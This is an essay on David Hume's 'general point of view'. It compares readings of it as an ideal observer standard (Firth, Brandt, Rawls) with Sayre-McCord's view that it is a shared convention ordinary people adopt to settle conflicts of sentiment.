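# Hume's general point of view: shared convention or ideal observer?

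## The problem Hume's general point of view was meant to solve

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) used "the general point of view", or "the common point of view", for the standpoint from which people judge one another's characters, whatever their own situation. He introduced the idea in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) and restated it in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He needed it because his theory bases moral judgment on feeling, and feelings vary with a person's situation and from person to person much more than moral judgments do.

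Philosophers still disagree about what this standpoint is. Some think it belongs to an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial, and whose reactions settle what is virtuous. Others think it is a standard that ordinary people can share, and that they adopt it because it lets them talk and live together. That would make it close to what Hume called a convention. Both camps rely on the same few paragraphs in Hume, which make little sense without the theory of feeling behind them.

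### Virtue as something people feel

Hume was arguing against the moral rationalists, who thought that reason alone discovers right and wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* recounts that one of them, Samuel Clarke, held that denying that it is wrong to kill an innocent person is as irrational as denying that three times three is nine. Hume replied that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. You don't find the vice "till you turn your reflection into your own breast" and come upon a feeling of disapproval there. He compares virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the philosophy of his day placed in the perceiver's mind. He concludes that morality "is more properly felt than judg'd of".

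The moral feeling is a particular kind of pleasure or pain. Good wine and good music both please us, but in different ways, so we don't call the wine harmonious. Contemplating a good character gives another distinct pleasure, which Hume usually calls approbation. We feel it toward a lasting quality of mind, and a single action matters only as a sign of such a quality. Long before he introduces the general point of view, Hume adds that the feeling is moral only when we consider the character "without reference to our particular interest". An enemy's good qualities may therefore earn our esteem even though they hurt us, but Hume admits that we seldom distinguish an enemy's opposition from real villainy.

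Reason still has a large role in moral judgment. In an appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume says that we use reason to find out what a quality tends to bring about, and he insists that we must know the relevant facts before we can feel approval or blame that counts as a verdict. He contrasts Oedipus, who did not know that the man he killed was his father, with Nero, who knew that Agrippina was his mother. Once the facts are known, reason has no further role and feeling determines the verdict. Hume accordingly defines virtue as "whatever mental action or quality gives to a spectator the pleasing sentiment of approbation". He does not specify which spectator, and much of the later dispute is about who that spectator should be.

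### How sympathy produces approbation

It is not obvious why a stranger's character should please anybody. Hume's explanation is sympathy. He uses the word for the process by which the idea of another person's feeling becomes a feeling in oneself, not for pity.

The process depends on Hume's general theory of mind, in which a feeling (an "impression") and the thought of that feeling (an "idea") differ only in force and liveliness. A spectator forms an idea of a passion by seeing its signs in someone's face or voice, or by seeing its usual causes. Hume supposes that watching bandages being laid out and irons heated for an operation would fill him with pity and terror even before the surgeon began. He assumes that each of us has a constantly present and extremely lively impression of himself, and that some of this liveliness spreads to whatever the mind connects with the self. If the other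 person resembles the spectator, stands nearby, or is a relative, the idea of her passion gains liveliness through that connection until it turns into the passion itself. Human beings are similar enough for this to happen between any two of them, as motion passes from one string to the rest among "strings equally wound up".

Hume argues that approbation comes from sympathy. Most of the qualities we praise are useful to somebody, and a means pleases us only if its end does. The end here is the happiness of people who may be nothing to us, which can please us only by sympathy. Hume tests this on the case of a man whose main recommendation is a dexterity in business that has got him out of great difficulties. The man is a stranger and his skill serves only himself, yet Hume finds an esteem for him "immediately to arise in me". Hume thus identifies four sources of merit. We approve of a quality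 because it is useful to others, useful to the person who has it, immediately agreeable to others, or immediately agreeable to the person who has it.

This sympathy can be weak. A visitor may dislike a badly planned house on the owner's behalf and still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Hume needs this point because elsewhere in the *Treatise* he describes human generosity as quite limited, and he has to explain how people with so little of it can approve of what benefits strangers.

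Sympathy is also uneven. If its liveliness depends on how others are related to us, people with closer relations to us will move us more. Nearness is one such relation. Hume points to men of good family who have lost their money and leave home to do manual work among strangers, because contempt hurts less when it does not come from kin and neighbours. Similarity of country, language or temperament also strengthens sympathy. A mild man puts more benevolence into his picture of perfect virtue than a bold man does, because each enters more warmly into sentiments like his own. Self-interest competes with sympathy, because what a person stands to gain or lose affects him more than nearly anything he feels through sympathy.

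### The two objections

Hume saw that the unevenness of sympathy threatened his account, and he stated the objection himself in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, the section of the *Treatise* that contains most of its discussion of the general point of view. We sympathize more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners. Yet we approve equally of "the same moral qualities in China as in England". If a supposed cause varies while its effect does not, it is probably the wrong cause, so the objector concludes that esteem does not come from sympathy.

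His second objection is about luck. A person with a generous and capable character may end up in a dungeon or a desert, where the character does nobody any good, and we esteem him all the same. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", as Hume puts it. But sympathy was supposed to work by passing on to us the pleasure of the people who benefit from a character, so a character that benefits nobody should gain no esteem this way.

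The two difficulties are different enough that one answer may not cover both. In the Chinese case, many people benefit, but the judge is too far away to feel much on their account. In the dungeon case, the judge could be standing next to the prisoner, but the prisoner's virtue benefits no one. Moving the judge, even in imagination, does not by itself supply the missing benefits.

### Steady viewpoints, usual effects and the circle

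Hume begins his answer to the first objection by arguing that it applies equally to every rival theory. Approbation certainly does not come from reason, he says, so it must come from some sentiment, and any sentiment will vary with distance. Nobody gets the same lively pleasure from the virtues of a Greek who died two thousand years ago as from those of a close friend. This reply works against other theories that base morality on feeling, but it works against a rationalist like Clarke only if Hume's earlier arguments against rationalism are sound.

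Hume observes that our situation keeps changing, so that today's stranger may be next month's friend, and that different people stand in different relations to the person they are discussing. If each of us spoke only from his own position, it would be "impossible we cou'd ever converse together on any reasonable terms". To avoid the resulting contradictions and reach a more stable judgment, "we fix on some steady and general points of view" and place ourselves there in thought. Hume thinks we already correct what we see in the same way. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than up close, but we do not say that it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look if we were nearer.

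Hume's moral example compares a diligent and faithful servant with Marcus Brutus, the Roman who joined in killing Julius Caesar. The servant is in the house every day and may well excite more love and kindness than a figure in a history book. We do not say for that reason that the servant has the more laudable character. We know that "were we to approach equally near to that renown'd patriot", he would command far more affection and admiration, so we judge by a feeling we do not have but know we would have. Hume says we learn from experience to correct our feelings in this way, and that where a feeling will not change, we can at least correct what we say.

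Hume later thought worse of Brutus. In the *Enquiry* he says that people once praised the killing of tyrants because it rid the world of monsters, but that experience has since shown that it makes princes more suspicious and more cruel, so Brutus is now a "very improper" model for imitation. This revision leaves the example intact. The earlier admirers went wrong because they were mistaken about what conduct like his usually leads to, not because they stood too near to Brutus or too far away.

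Stability alone does not justify a viewpoint, since our judgments would also be stable if we all judged every character by its effects on the King of France. Near the end of the same section of the *Treatise*, Hume explains why one viewpoint is better than others. People's pleasures and interests differ, so they could never agree in their judgments unless they chose "some common point of view" from which the object would look the same to all of them. When the object is somebody's character, the only interests that look the same to every spectator are those of the person himself and of the people connected with him. My interest in Brutus may differ from yours, but the interest of Brutus's friends is the same whichever of us considers it. Such interests affect us more faintly than our own, but they are more constant and "are alone admitted in speculation as the standard of virtue and morality".

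Hume calls the people who regularly deal with the person under judgment "that narrow circle, in which any person moves". He looks to them partly because we need agreement, and partly because we know from experience that human generosity seldom reaches beyond friends and family, or at most one's country, and we do not demand the impossible of anybody. So we ask whether a man is useful and agreeable within his own circle, as a safe companion, an easy friend, a gentle master or an indulgent father. If we would wish to stand in every relation of life to him, his character is to that extent perfect.

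The circle grows with a person's station. In *Why Utility pleases*, the fifth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume observes that we judge a statesman by the good or ill he does his own country, "without regard to the prejudice which he brings on its enemies and rivals". The general point of view is therefore less impartial than the word suggests. The judge ignores his own connection with the people in the circle, so a Frenchman and an Englishman ought to reach the same verdict on an English minister, but that verdict may leave out what the minister did to France. Hume defends this in only one sentence, with the empirical claim that mankind as a whole does better when people attend to their own communities than it would under "loose indeterminate views to the good of a species".

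Hume appeals to the imagination to explain the case of the prisoner in the dungeon. A well-designed house pleases us even if we know that nobody will ever live in it, and so does fertile soil in an uninhabited country. When a thing is fully fitted to produce some good, the imagination moves from the cause to its usual effect even if other necessary circumstances are missing, and the thought of that effect is enough to please us. In the *Enquiry* he uses the example of a peach tree. We call one tree better than another because it bears better fruit, and we would still say so if snails had eaten this year's crop. The judge therefore considers the tendency of the character, meaning the good or harm that a person like this would ordinarily do to the people around him.

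A good disposition still pleases us more when it meets with good fortune than when fortune has made it useless, but we do not call it more virtuous. Hume compares this to distance, where we also feel a difference but discount it in our judgment. Someone who judges from the general point of view makes both corrections. He considers how a character usually affects its owner and its owner's circle, and sets aside his own stake in the matter, his distance from it, and the accidents that helped or hindered its effects.

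Hume does not claim that people do this wholeheartedly. He thinks men seldom love what is far away and brings them no benefit, and seldom forgive opposition, however justified. In such cases we say that reason requires impartiality but our passions will not follow. By "reason" he means here a calm, general passion that takes a distant view, so the remark does not commit him to rationalism. Our feelings may not follow the general standard, but it is good enough for talk and serves our purposes "in company, in the pulpit, on the theatre, and in the schools".

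### How the Enquiry restates the answer

Eleven years later, Hume restated his account in the *Enquiry* with less theoretical apparatus. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) describes the two books as broadly similar in moral theory but very different in approach, with the *Treatise* starting from a theory of the mind and the *Enquiry* from the moral judgments that people generally accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* likewise finds that the *Enquiry* recasts central ideas of the *Treatise* in a more accessible style, with important differences.

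Hume takes up the objection from distance again by comparing a patriot who serves our own country in our own time with one who benefited a remote age. We feel more for the first, though we may admit that their merit is equal. Judgment corrects the feeling as it corrects our sight. We do not think an object has shrunk when it is twice as far away and its image is half the size. Hume also returns to the need for conversation. Language is "formed for general use", he says, so its words of praise and blame must conform to sentiments that arise from the general interests of the community. He says that talking with one another makes us form "some general unalterable standard", in a sentence taken almost word for word from the *Treatise*.

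In the same section Hume rejects one explanation of the Brutus example, that we admire an ancient hero because we imagine ourselves as his contemporaries and feel pleased at the advantages we would have had from him. Hume calls this "a weak subterfuge", since a real sentiment cannot arise from an interest that we know to be imaginary. So coming nearer to Brutus does not involve calculating what he would have done for us.

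Hume states most clearly what moral language requires in the Conclusion, the final section of the *Enquiry*. A man who calls another his enemy or rival, he writes, speaks the language of self-love. If he calls him "vicious" or "depraved", he expects his whole audience to agree, so he must leave his private situation and choose a point of view he shares with them. He must "touch a string, to which all mankind have an accord and symphony". The underlying sentiment has to meet two conditions. Everyone must have it, so that the same object wins general approval, and it must extend to everyone, so that people can praise or blame even the conduct of those remote from them. Avarice and ambition, however strong, meet neither condition. Both are met by the sentiment Hume now calls humanity, a concern for the happiness of others that he treats as a basic fact about people and does not explain further.

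This changes the emphasis of Hume's account somewhat. In the *Treatise*, people come to agree because they consider the same thing, the interests of those in the judged person's circle. In the *Conclusion*, Hume relies more on their having the same feeling: "the humanity of one man is the humanity of every one". He can only mean that this feeling leads everyone to favor the same things, since he grants that some people have much more of it than others, and he keeps the correction for distance.

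People who fail to take up the common viewpoint still tend to pretend that they have. In a note to this section, Hume contrasts a "savage", who forever hates a man he has faced in battle, with people used to society, who reflect that their adversary is serving his own country as they serve theirs. These people still get angry, but they feel obliged to express this private passion in moral terms, so they accuse him of malice or injustice.

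### Three questions

Interpreters of these passages often treat three questions as if they were one.

It is unclear what a person must do to take up the general point of view. Hume sometimes describes it as feeling sympathy with those who deal with the person being judged, and sometimes as knowing "from reflection" what we would feel if we were closer. A historian who is unmoved by Brutus but correctly predicts that Brutus's companions would have warmed to him has this knowledge without the sympathy. It is also unclear how much the judge must know about a character's effects to take up this point of view.

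What makes a judgment from that standpoint correct is a separate question. People who admired Brutus for killing a tyrant may have fully set aside their own interests and still been wrong. An account of correctness has to explain what they were wrong about, or by what measure. Hume calls the interests of the person and the circle the "standard of virtue", which tells us what a judge should consider, but not whose response to those interests settles the matter or why that response has authority over anyone else's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of correctness from the question of motive and reports that scholars are divided on it.

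Hume is most explicit about why people adopt the general point of view at all. They are tired of contradicting one another and their own earlier judgments, and they want to be able to talk. His comparison with eyesight gives a reason to doubt that a judgment is correct simply because it comes from the standpoint that makes conversation possible. We correct for distance when we talk about the size of a ship, and we could hardly talk about ships otherwise, but it is the ship's actual length that makes our statement of its size true. Hume cannot explain virtue in the same way. A character's tendencies belong to the character, but on his theory no tendency is a virtue apart from somebody's approval of it. One possibility is that the need for a common language helps determine which moral judgments are correct, although it doesn't determine which measurements of ships are. Otherwise, the response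 of some suitably placed spectator must make moral judgments correct, as the ship's length does for statements of its size.

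## The case for an ideal observer

If someone's response has to determine which moral judgments are correct, an ideal observer is an obvious candidate. According to the ideal observer theory, a trait is a virtue if and only if an observer with certain specified features would approve of it, and it is a virtue because the observer would approve.

An ideal observer theorist holds that honesty is a virtue only because an observer with perfect information and perfect fairness would approve of it. As Kawall (2006) points out in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, the observer does not simply recognize a rightness that was already there. Even a rationalist like Clarke could accept an observer who did that, since he thought reason could discover that honesty is a virtue, and a perfectly informed and fair observer would presumably approve of it. The ideal observer theorist's order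 of explanation suits Hume, who denied that a murder contains any vice for a judge to find apart from somebody's feeling about it.

Nobody has to believe that such an observer exists. The claim is about what she would feel if she did, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. Nor does anyone have to imitate her when deciding what to think of a neighbour. Kawall treats the theory as an account of what makes moral judgments true, and leaves people free to reach those judgments by whatever methods work. (Whether anyone can find out what she would approve of is a further worry, and a serious one.)

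### Firth's observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known version of the theory in a 1952 article, "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, explains that by absolutism Firth meant that moral statements contain no hidden reference to the speaker. "I have a headache" is about whoever says it, but Firth thought that what "murder is wrong" is about doesn't change with the speaker. He proposed that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions.

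Ben-Moshe notes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Richard Brandt, another American who took up the theory, differed in using the observer mainly as a standard of correctness. Brandt's use is easier to find in Hume. A shopkeeper who called his rival vicious in 1740 was hardly talking about a being who knows everything, but that being's response might still determine whether he was right.

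Firth's observer knows every fact except the moral ones. Without this exception the account would be circular, because an observer who already knew which traits were virtues couldn't help to explain what makes them virtues. Omniscience seems unnecessary for judging one theft, but requiring only the relevant facts means first deciding which facts are relevant, and that looks like a moral question itself. Brandt proposed a way to define "relevantly informed" without the circularity, and if it works, the observer doesn't need to know nearly as much.

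She also has extraordinary powers of imagination, which Firth called omnipercipience. Two people may both know that a famine has killed thousands, but only one may be able to picture it. Some moralists had suggested that people fail to treat strangers like brothers largely because they cannot imagine strangers' joys and sorrows as vividly, and Firth took this as a sign that the observer needs such powers. The suggestion is close to Hume's own account of why sympathy is uneven. An observer who pictured everybody's feelings equally vividly could easily esteem the same qualities equally in China and in England.

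Firth's observer must be both disinterested and dispassionate, traits that overlap but differ. A disinterested observer has nothing to gain or lose, while a dispassionate one has no hatred, jealousy or favouritism toward particular people. A juror with no stake in a trial may still loathe the defendant. The observer must also be consistent, so she can't approve of an act one day and condemn the same act the next. In all other respects she is a normal human being, which matters a great deal because her feelings come from her human nature. A being with complete information but no human emotions might contemplate a murder and feel nothing.

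Firth considered adding love and compassion to the list and decided against it. He saw no logical mistake in adding them, but he doubted that love itself makes people better judges. He thought that what helps them judge is the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with compassion. The British philosopher Jonathan Harrison, commenting on the article in 1956, rejected a dispassionate observer in favor of Adam Smith's spectator, whose sympathy stirs passions in him.

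A Humean has to side with Harrison here. In Hume's theory approbation comes from sympathy, and knowledge and fairness can't produce it by themselves, so a Humean ideal observer needs sympathy, either as part of being normal or as a separate characteristic. By 1971 Harrison had come to think that nobody could write substantive character traits into the observer without arguing in a circle. Hume can probably escape this objection because he describes sympathy as a mechanism, no more virtuous in itself than the vibration of a string, and can include it without assuming that anything is a virtue. Benevolence would be harder to include, since Hume certainly counts it as a virtue, but Campbell argues that he never builds it into the general point of view; it is something people approve of when they judge from that point of view.

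### The observer in Hume's texts

In *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, Sayre-McCord (1994) argues against finding an ideal observer in Hume but admits that the temptation is "almost irresistible". He lists several philosophers who read Hume this way, including Firth himself, Harrison in *Hume's Moral Epistemology* (1976), Ronald Glossop in "The Nature of Hume's Ethics" (1967), and John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

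"Hume held an ideal observer theory" can mean several things, depending on whose ideal observer is meant. Firth's is dispassionate. Rawls described an "impartial sympathetic spectator", whom he connected with classical utilitarianism and who organizes "the desires of all persons into one coherent system of desire". Hume's judge feels through sympathy, as Rawls's spectator does and Firth's observer need not. But Hume's judge considers the circle of the person being judged, while Rawls's spectator considers everyone. Kawall, who defends ideal observer theories, calls it controversial whether Hume held one and claims only that he was at least a clear precursor.

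Hume's definition of virtue does have the form of an ideal observer theory. A virtue is whatever quality gives "a spectator" the pleasing sentiment of approbation, so the spectator's response determines what counts as a virtue. Sayre-McCord grants that it is natural to picture this spectator as fully informed and free of prejudice. If any spectator would do, a trait would become a virtue whenever an ignorant or biased person happened to like it. Similarly, in the *Treatise*, people call an action vicious if it gives uneasiness "upon the general survey", which suggests that a quick, one-sided look isn't enough.

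Kim (2018), in *Sympathy and Reflection in Hume’s Philosophy*, quotes a note in the *Enquiry* where Hume defines virtue as a quality "agreeable to or approved by everyone, who considers or contemplates it". Hume can't have meant everyone, since Brutus's admirers and his later critics considered the same act and disagreed about it. The definition must therefore exclude some spectators, and the ideal observer reading supplies a principle for excluding them.

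But Hume doesn't state that principle in either place. Right after defining virtue in the first appendix to the *Enquiry*, he proposes to examine "a plain matter of fact", which actions win a spectator's approval, and to draw general observations from what he finds. He plans to study the approvals people actually have. Those approvals could be evidence of what an ideal observer would feel, but these sentences alone don't suggest such an observer.

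The next paragraph of the appendix is much better evidence. Hume contrasts moral deliberation with geometry. A geometer starts from the known relations in a triangle and works out an unknown one. A moral judge must know all the objects and all their relations before approving or blaming "from a comparison of the whole". Until we know whether a dead man was the aggressor, we can't tell whether his killer is a criminal, and we should suspend judgment. Once we know every circumstance, "the understanding has no farther room to operate", and the approval or blame that follows comes from the heart.

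This matches Firth's order, in which the non-moral facts come first and the reaction follows. It also gives Hume a reason to fault some sincere approvals. But reading omniscience into the passage would be a stretch. Hume worries about ignorance of a "material circumstance", such as who struck first, not of irrelevant facts such as the killer's shoe size. He expects ordinary people to meet the condition by making inquiries and withholding judgment until they have finished. His purpose in the passage is to show that reason doesn't discover virtue, so he wants all the facts in first, leaving reason nothing more to find. This supports the view that ignorance spoils a moral verdict, but not the stronger view that an all-knowing judge is the measure of virtue.

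In the opening section of the *Enquiry*, Hume wrote that in the fine arts we often need much reasoning "in order to feel the proper sentiment", and that argument can correct a "false relish". He added that moral beauty needs the same help from our intellectual faculties. It is hard to see what "proper" could mean if every feeling were as good as any other.

### Good critics and good judges of character

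Hume comes closest to describing an ideal observer when he writes about art. In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), he faces much the same problem as in his moral theory. Beauty depends on how people respond to a poem, and their responses differ widely, yet everyone thinks some are better than others. He argues that, just as we judge an object's true colour by how it looks to healthy eyes in daylight, we should judge beauty by the responses of people whose minds are in a comparably sound state. These are critics with good sense, delicate feeling, long practice, a wide range of comparison and no prejudice. Their "joint verdict", he concludes, is the true standard of taste and beauty.

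Hume lists features and then claims that the responses of people who have them set the standard. Nothing he wrote about morals has this form so plainly. His account of prejudice also sounds much like the general point of view, since a critic who is the author's friend or enemy must set the relationship aside and consider himself "as a man in general".

Even so, these critics differ from Firth's observer because they are real people, if hard to find, and they don't always agree. Hume allows that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken. If every critic were ideal, any one critic's verdict would be enough. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume’s General Point of View*, emphasizes the word "joint" and builds a more modest observer theory on it.

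A defender of the ideal observer reading can answer an objection based on a story in the essay. Hume borrows from *Don Quixote* a tale of two men who taste a good wine. One finds a hint of leather in it and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The objection is that if good critics are like these tasters, they detect beauty and don't make it. The defender can reply that the key stands for the qualities of a poem, which a critic detects, while the poem's beauty lies in the pleasure those qualities naturally give. Hume probably meant this, since he says in the essay that beauty isn't a quality in objects, though some qualities in objects are fitted by nature to produce the feeling of beauty.

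Hume also says that few people are qualified to judge works of art, even in the most polished ages. If the moral standard works like the standard of taste, it might seem that few people are qualified to judge character either. Kim quotes the Hume scholar Elizabeth Radcliffe, who finds the essay on taste puzzling because Hume seems to leave judgments of beauty to a handful of experts, whereas in the *Treatise* they seem open to everyone, as moral judgments are.

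The conclusion about character doesn't follow, because good critics are rare for reasons specific to art. Delicacy of taste is uncommon, and most people haven't read enough epic poems to compare them. Judging whether someone is a safe companion or a cruel master can take many facts and some effort to be fair, but people practice judging character every day from childhood. Hume also thinks everyone has the sentiment of humanity to some degree, while he doesn't assume the same of an ear for verse.

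In the same essay, Hume lets ordinary moral judgment count against even the greatest poets. Some of Homer's heroes are so inhumane that a reader can't share the poet's feelings about them, and Hume thinks this is a real blemish in the poems. He writes that a man confident of his moral standard will not "pervert the sentiments of his heart" to oblige any writer, and he doesn't tell this man to wait for the critics' joint verdict.

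Kim takes the demand for reasoning in the *Enquiry* to mean that the general point of view is no longer accessible to everyone. This seems too strong. Hume says that much reasoning is often necessary. That makes some cases hard for anybody, but it doesn't put most cases beyond most people. Kim still rejects the ideal observer reading, because Hume appeals to a principle that is universal in human beings, and nobody has to be ideal to have it. An ideal observer theorist can agree, since she doesn't require ordinary judges to be ideal either. But she must accept that Hume's observer judges by a feeling that ordinary people share.

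### What the theory would do for Hume

The ideal observer reading appeals partly because it would answer an old objection to Hume. Goodine (2012), in *Of The Standard of Sentiments*, finds the objection in both Hume's Scottish contemporary Thomas Reid and the twentieth-century philosopher Philippa Foot. Reid objected that Hume's moral judge "ought to be called a feeler". Foot argued that if people who talk about virtue are reporting their own feelings, we have no way to decide which of two opinions is correct, whereas a voyage around the globe can prove someone wrong who thinks the earth is flat.

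On an ideal observer account, moral claims can be mistaken. *Hume's Ethics and the Ideal Observer Account of Moral Predicates* treats a moral claim as an empirical prediction about how normal, sensitive and unbiased people would react if they were fully acquainted with the case, and such a prediction can be false. The early admirers of Brutus were in effect predicting that such people would approve of killing tyrants, and they were wrong because they didn't know what it usually leads to.

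The theory also explains how moral disagreement can be real. If one man praises Brutus and another condemns him, they contradict each other because both are talking about the same observer's response. If "virtuous" meant "pleasing to me", they could both be speaking the truth about themselves. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on the ground that it makes such disagreement real.

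This only works if all ideal observers would react alike. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, considered the possibility that they would agree on some questions but not others, which would place the theory between objectivism and relativism. Hume's psychology gives some reason to doubt that they would always agree, since his mild man and his bold man picture perfect virtue differently. Neither full information nor disinterestedness would obviously remove that difference. Firth would have to say either that a normal observer has a particular temperament or that temperament stops mattering once people know enough.

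In 1955 Brandt listed seven merits of Firth's theory, several of which concern things Hume was also trying to explain. One is that the theory accounts for the variety of things we approve of. Honesty, wit and skill in business have little in common except that they please people who contemplate them, which is roughly what Hume found when he identified four different sources of merit. Brandt also thought the theory explained how facts bear on moral questions, why we want advice from knowledgeable, impartial people, and why we discard earlier opinions when we notice that they came from self-interest or a lack of information.

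Brandt also counted it as an advantage over the emotive theory, on which moral judgments express the speaker's attitudes, that someone's verdict can differ from her own attitude, as when she loves her servant more than Brutus but ranks Brutus higher. Yet feeling remains central to the ideal observer theory, because without the observer's feelings there would be no virtue. This combination attracts many philosophers because it allows moral opinions to be correct or incorrect without positing moral facts that hold independently of every possible response. Kim lists the avoidance of such facts as one of the reading's two attractive features, the other being that it gives Hume a standard at all.

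But Brandt was praising Firth, not interpreting Hume. Even if the theory would have served Hume well, that is only weak evidence that he held it. Most of these merits also come from having some standard other than the speaker's present feelings. We need to correct for ignorance and bias to get them, but it isn't clear that we need omniscience.

### How ideal the observer has to be

Firth thought that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". In 1944, the British philosopher C. D. Broad had analysed moral judgments in terms of the emotions of any human being who might contemplate the act. Campbell notes that Broad idealized these human beings only a little, by excluding those who are ignorant or deluded. Kawall reports that ideal observer theorists commonly require the observer to have at least full information about the case being judged, and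 that many require omniscience.

Each feature added to the ideal observer removes a source of error but makes the observer less like the people whose feelings were supposed to matter. Each addition also needs some justification, since a critic can ask, as David Enoch has, why a theory that bases value on responses should idealize them at all.

Adam Smith, Hume's friend, set out to describe a modest observer in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). In his account of approval, which differs from Hume's, the spectator imagines being in another person's situation and approves if the resulting feeling matches that person's. According to Ben-Moshe, the standard then develops out of ordinary life. Other people judge us, and we learn to see ourselves as they do. We notice that real onlookers are often misinformed or have a stake in the matter. Because we want to deserve praise as well as receive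 it, we imagine an onlooker who has the facts and no particular connection with anyone involved.

In one passage Smith calls the impartial spectator "merely a man in general", which is almost exactly Hume's phrase for the unprejudiced critic. The spectator can overrule everyone present, but he has no divine powers, and we form our idea of him from experience of actual people.

Hume has no ideal observer in his moral theory. He says whose interests to consider from a given point of view, but he never lists the qualifications of the person who takes it up, so a reader has to assemble the list. Knowledge of the facts comes from the appendix to the *Enquiry*, while sympathy and freedom from private interest come mostly from the *Treatise*. The result is a well-informed and impartial human being who considers how a person's character usually affects the people around them.

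Campbell calls this spectator "idealized, if not fully ideal", and complains that Sayre-McCord defines ideal observer theory too narrowly. Sayre-McCord reserves the label for an observer who knows a character's actual effects on everyone and sympathizes equally with all of them. Hume's texts don't fit this observer well, because she would count the harm that an English minister did to France, which Hume leaves out, and she would see that the virtue of the man in the dungeon did nobody any good. If the label also covers someone as ordinary as Campbell's spectator, the textual case for the ideal observer reading is fairly strong.

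## Sayre-McCord's case for a standard people can share

The title of Sayre-McCord's 1994 paper claims both that Hume's general point of view isn't ideal and that it shouldn't be. The first claim is about Hume's texts and the second is about morality, so someone could accept the first and still think that Hume would have done better with an ideal observer.

Sayre-McCord connects the two claims by considering what people need a moral standard for. If they need it to settle the conflicts that their feelings get them into, a standard they can't use is no help to them, however perfect the judge behind it. His argument runs roughly like this:

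1. People's feelings of approval depend on their situation, so different people's approvals clash, and so do one person's approvals at different times.
2. At first the clash is only practical. People get in one another's way, but they don't yet contradict one another, because they have no shared moral terms to do it with.
3. They therefore have a reason to regulate their judgments by a common standard and not by whatever each of them happens to feel.
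4. A common standard will settle their conflicts only if it stays the same when their situations change, yields the same verdict whoever applies it, and is accessible to ordinary people.
5. The general point of view meets these demands. An ideal observer's point of view is stable and presumably yields a single verdict, but it isn't accessible.
6. The general point of view is therefore the right standard for moral judgment, and a trait is a virtue if and only if it would win approval from there.

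### Why approvals clash

Uneven sympathy is enough to make people's approvals conflict, and self-interest makes this worse. But people can also disagree after setting their own interests aside. In *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment* (2013), Sayre-McCord explains why by drawing on Hume's remark that approbation is a fainter kind of love.

Hume thinks love and pride arise in much the same way. A man who owns a beautiful house is proud of it, because the house pleases him and its connection with him turns his thoughts to himself. If the house belongs to his neighbour, the same pleasure leads him to love or esteem the neighbour. Moral approval resembles the second case. The thought of what someone's character trait does for people pleases us through sympathy, and this pleasure leads us to approve of that person.

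So approval, unlike a cheerful mood, always has grounds, and people can differ about them. Suppose two villagers without children are discussing a strict schoolmaster. One thinks of the pupils who will get good positions because of him, and the other thinks of the ones who lie awake dreading the morning. Neither villager has anything to gain, but they feel differently about him because they have different people in mind, or different beliefs about what strictness does. General agreement about the virtues hides many of these differences. Nearly everyone praises courage, but as Sayre-McCord points out, people disagree about who is brave and who is merely reckless.

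Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, denies that moral approvals vary with our sympathies. He starts from Hume's account of habit. A man hanging in a strong iron cage knows he is safe but is still afraid, because he has so often connected heights with falling. In the same way, Chamberlain argues, the thought of benevolence calls up the good that benevolence usually does, and this pleases us automatically whether the benevolent person lives in England or in China. Only love, affection and other nonmoral feelings vary. He thinks taking up the common point of view in the *Enquiry* only means keeping those feelings out of what we say about people.

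If this is right, habit would give people a common standard before they looked for one, and their need to agree wouldn't explain what the standard contains. But Hume twice writes in the *Treatise* as if the moral feelings themselves needed correcting, which is awkward for Chamberlain, who leaves open what Hume intended in that book. Habit also makes people agree only when they connect the same trait with the same effects. The two villagers don't, and neither did the people who admired Brutus and those who later condemned him.

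### Conflict before contradiction

Hume says that people adopt general points of view to prevent "continual contradictions". Sayre-McCord argues that Hume can't mean contradictory statements, at least not at the start, as when one villager calls the schoolmaster virtuous and another says he isn't. Two people contradict each other about whether someone is virtuous only if they use the word in the same sense, and they come to do that by adopting the general point of view. Since such contradictions can't arise until people have adopted it, people don't adopt it in order to prevent them.

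Practical conflict comes earlier. In Sayre-McCord's example, a parent objects to how another parent, acting out of concern for her own child, has treated his. Suppose she lifted his son off a swing so that her daughter could have a turn. He dislikes what she did and she likes it. Both can be true, so they haven't contradicted each other, but they can't both get their way. Sayre-McCord refers here to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common power over them would be at war. But the parents' quarrel doesn't depend on either of them being selfish. Each is acting from sympathy, and they would probably quarrel harder if they loved their children more.

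They can't easily agree to differ, either. In his essay on taste, Hume describes the view that if no feeling is more correct than another, each person should be content with his own and not try to regulate other people's. Sayre-McCord thinks this goes a bit far, because without any standard the mother has no particular reason to leave the father's feelings alone if she can change them.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard also denies that Hume's contradictions are logical ones, but she explains differently why people want to be rid of them. Aimatsu's *The Artificiality of the General Point of View in Hume's Ethics* sets out Korsgaard's account. People who disagree about someone catch each other's feelings by sympathy, so each ends up with opposed passions toward the same person, and this hurts. Hume mentions a violent lover who can't bear to hear his love condemned, though the condemnation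 has no other power over him. The two explanations are compatible, as the parents at the swing would have both a dispute to settle and an unpleasant feeling to escape.

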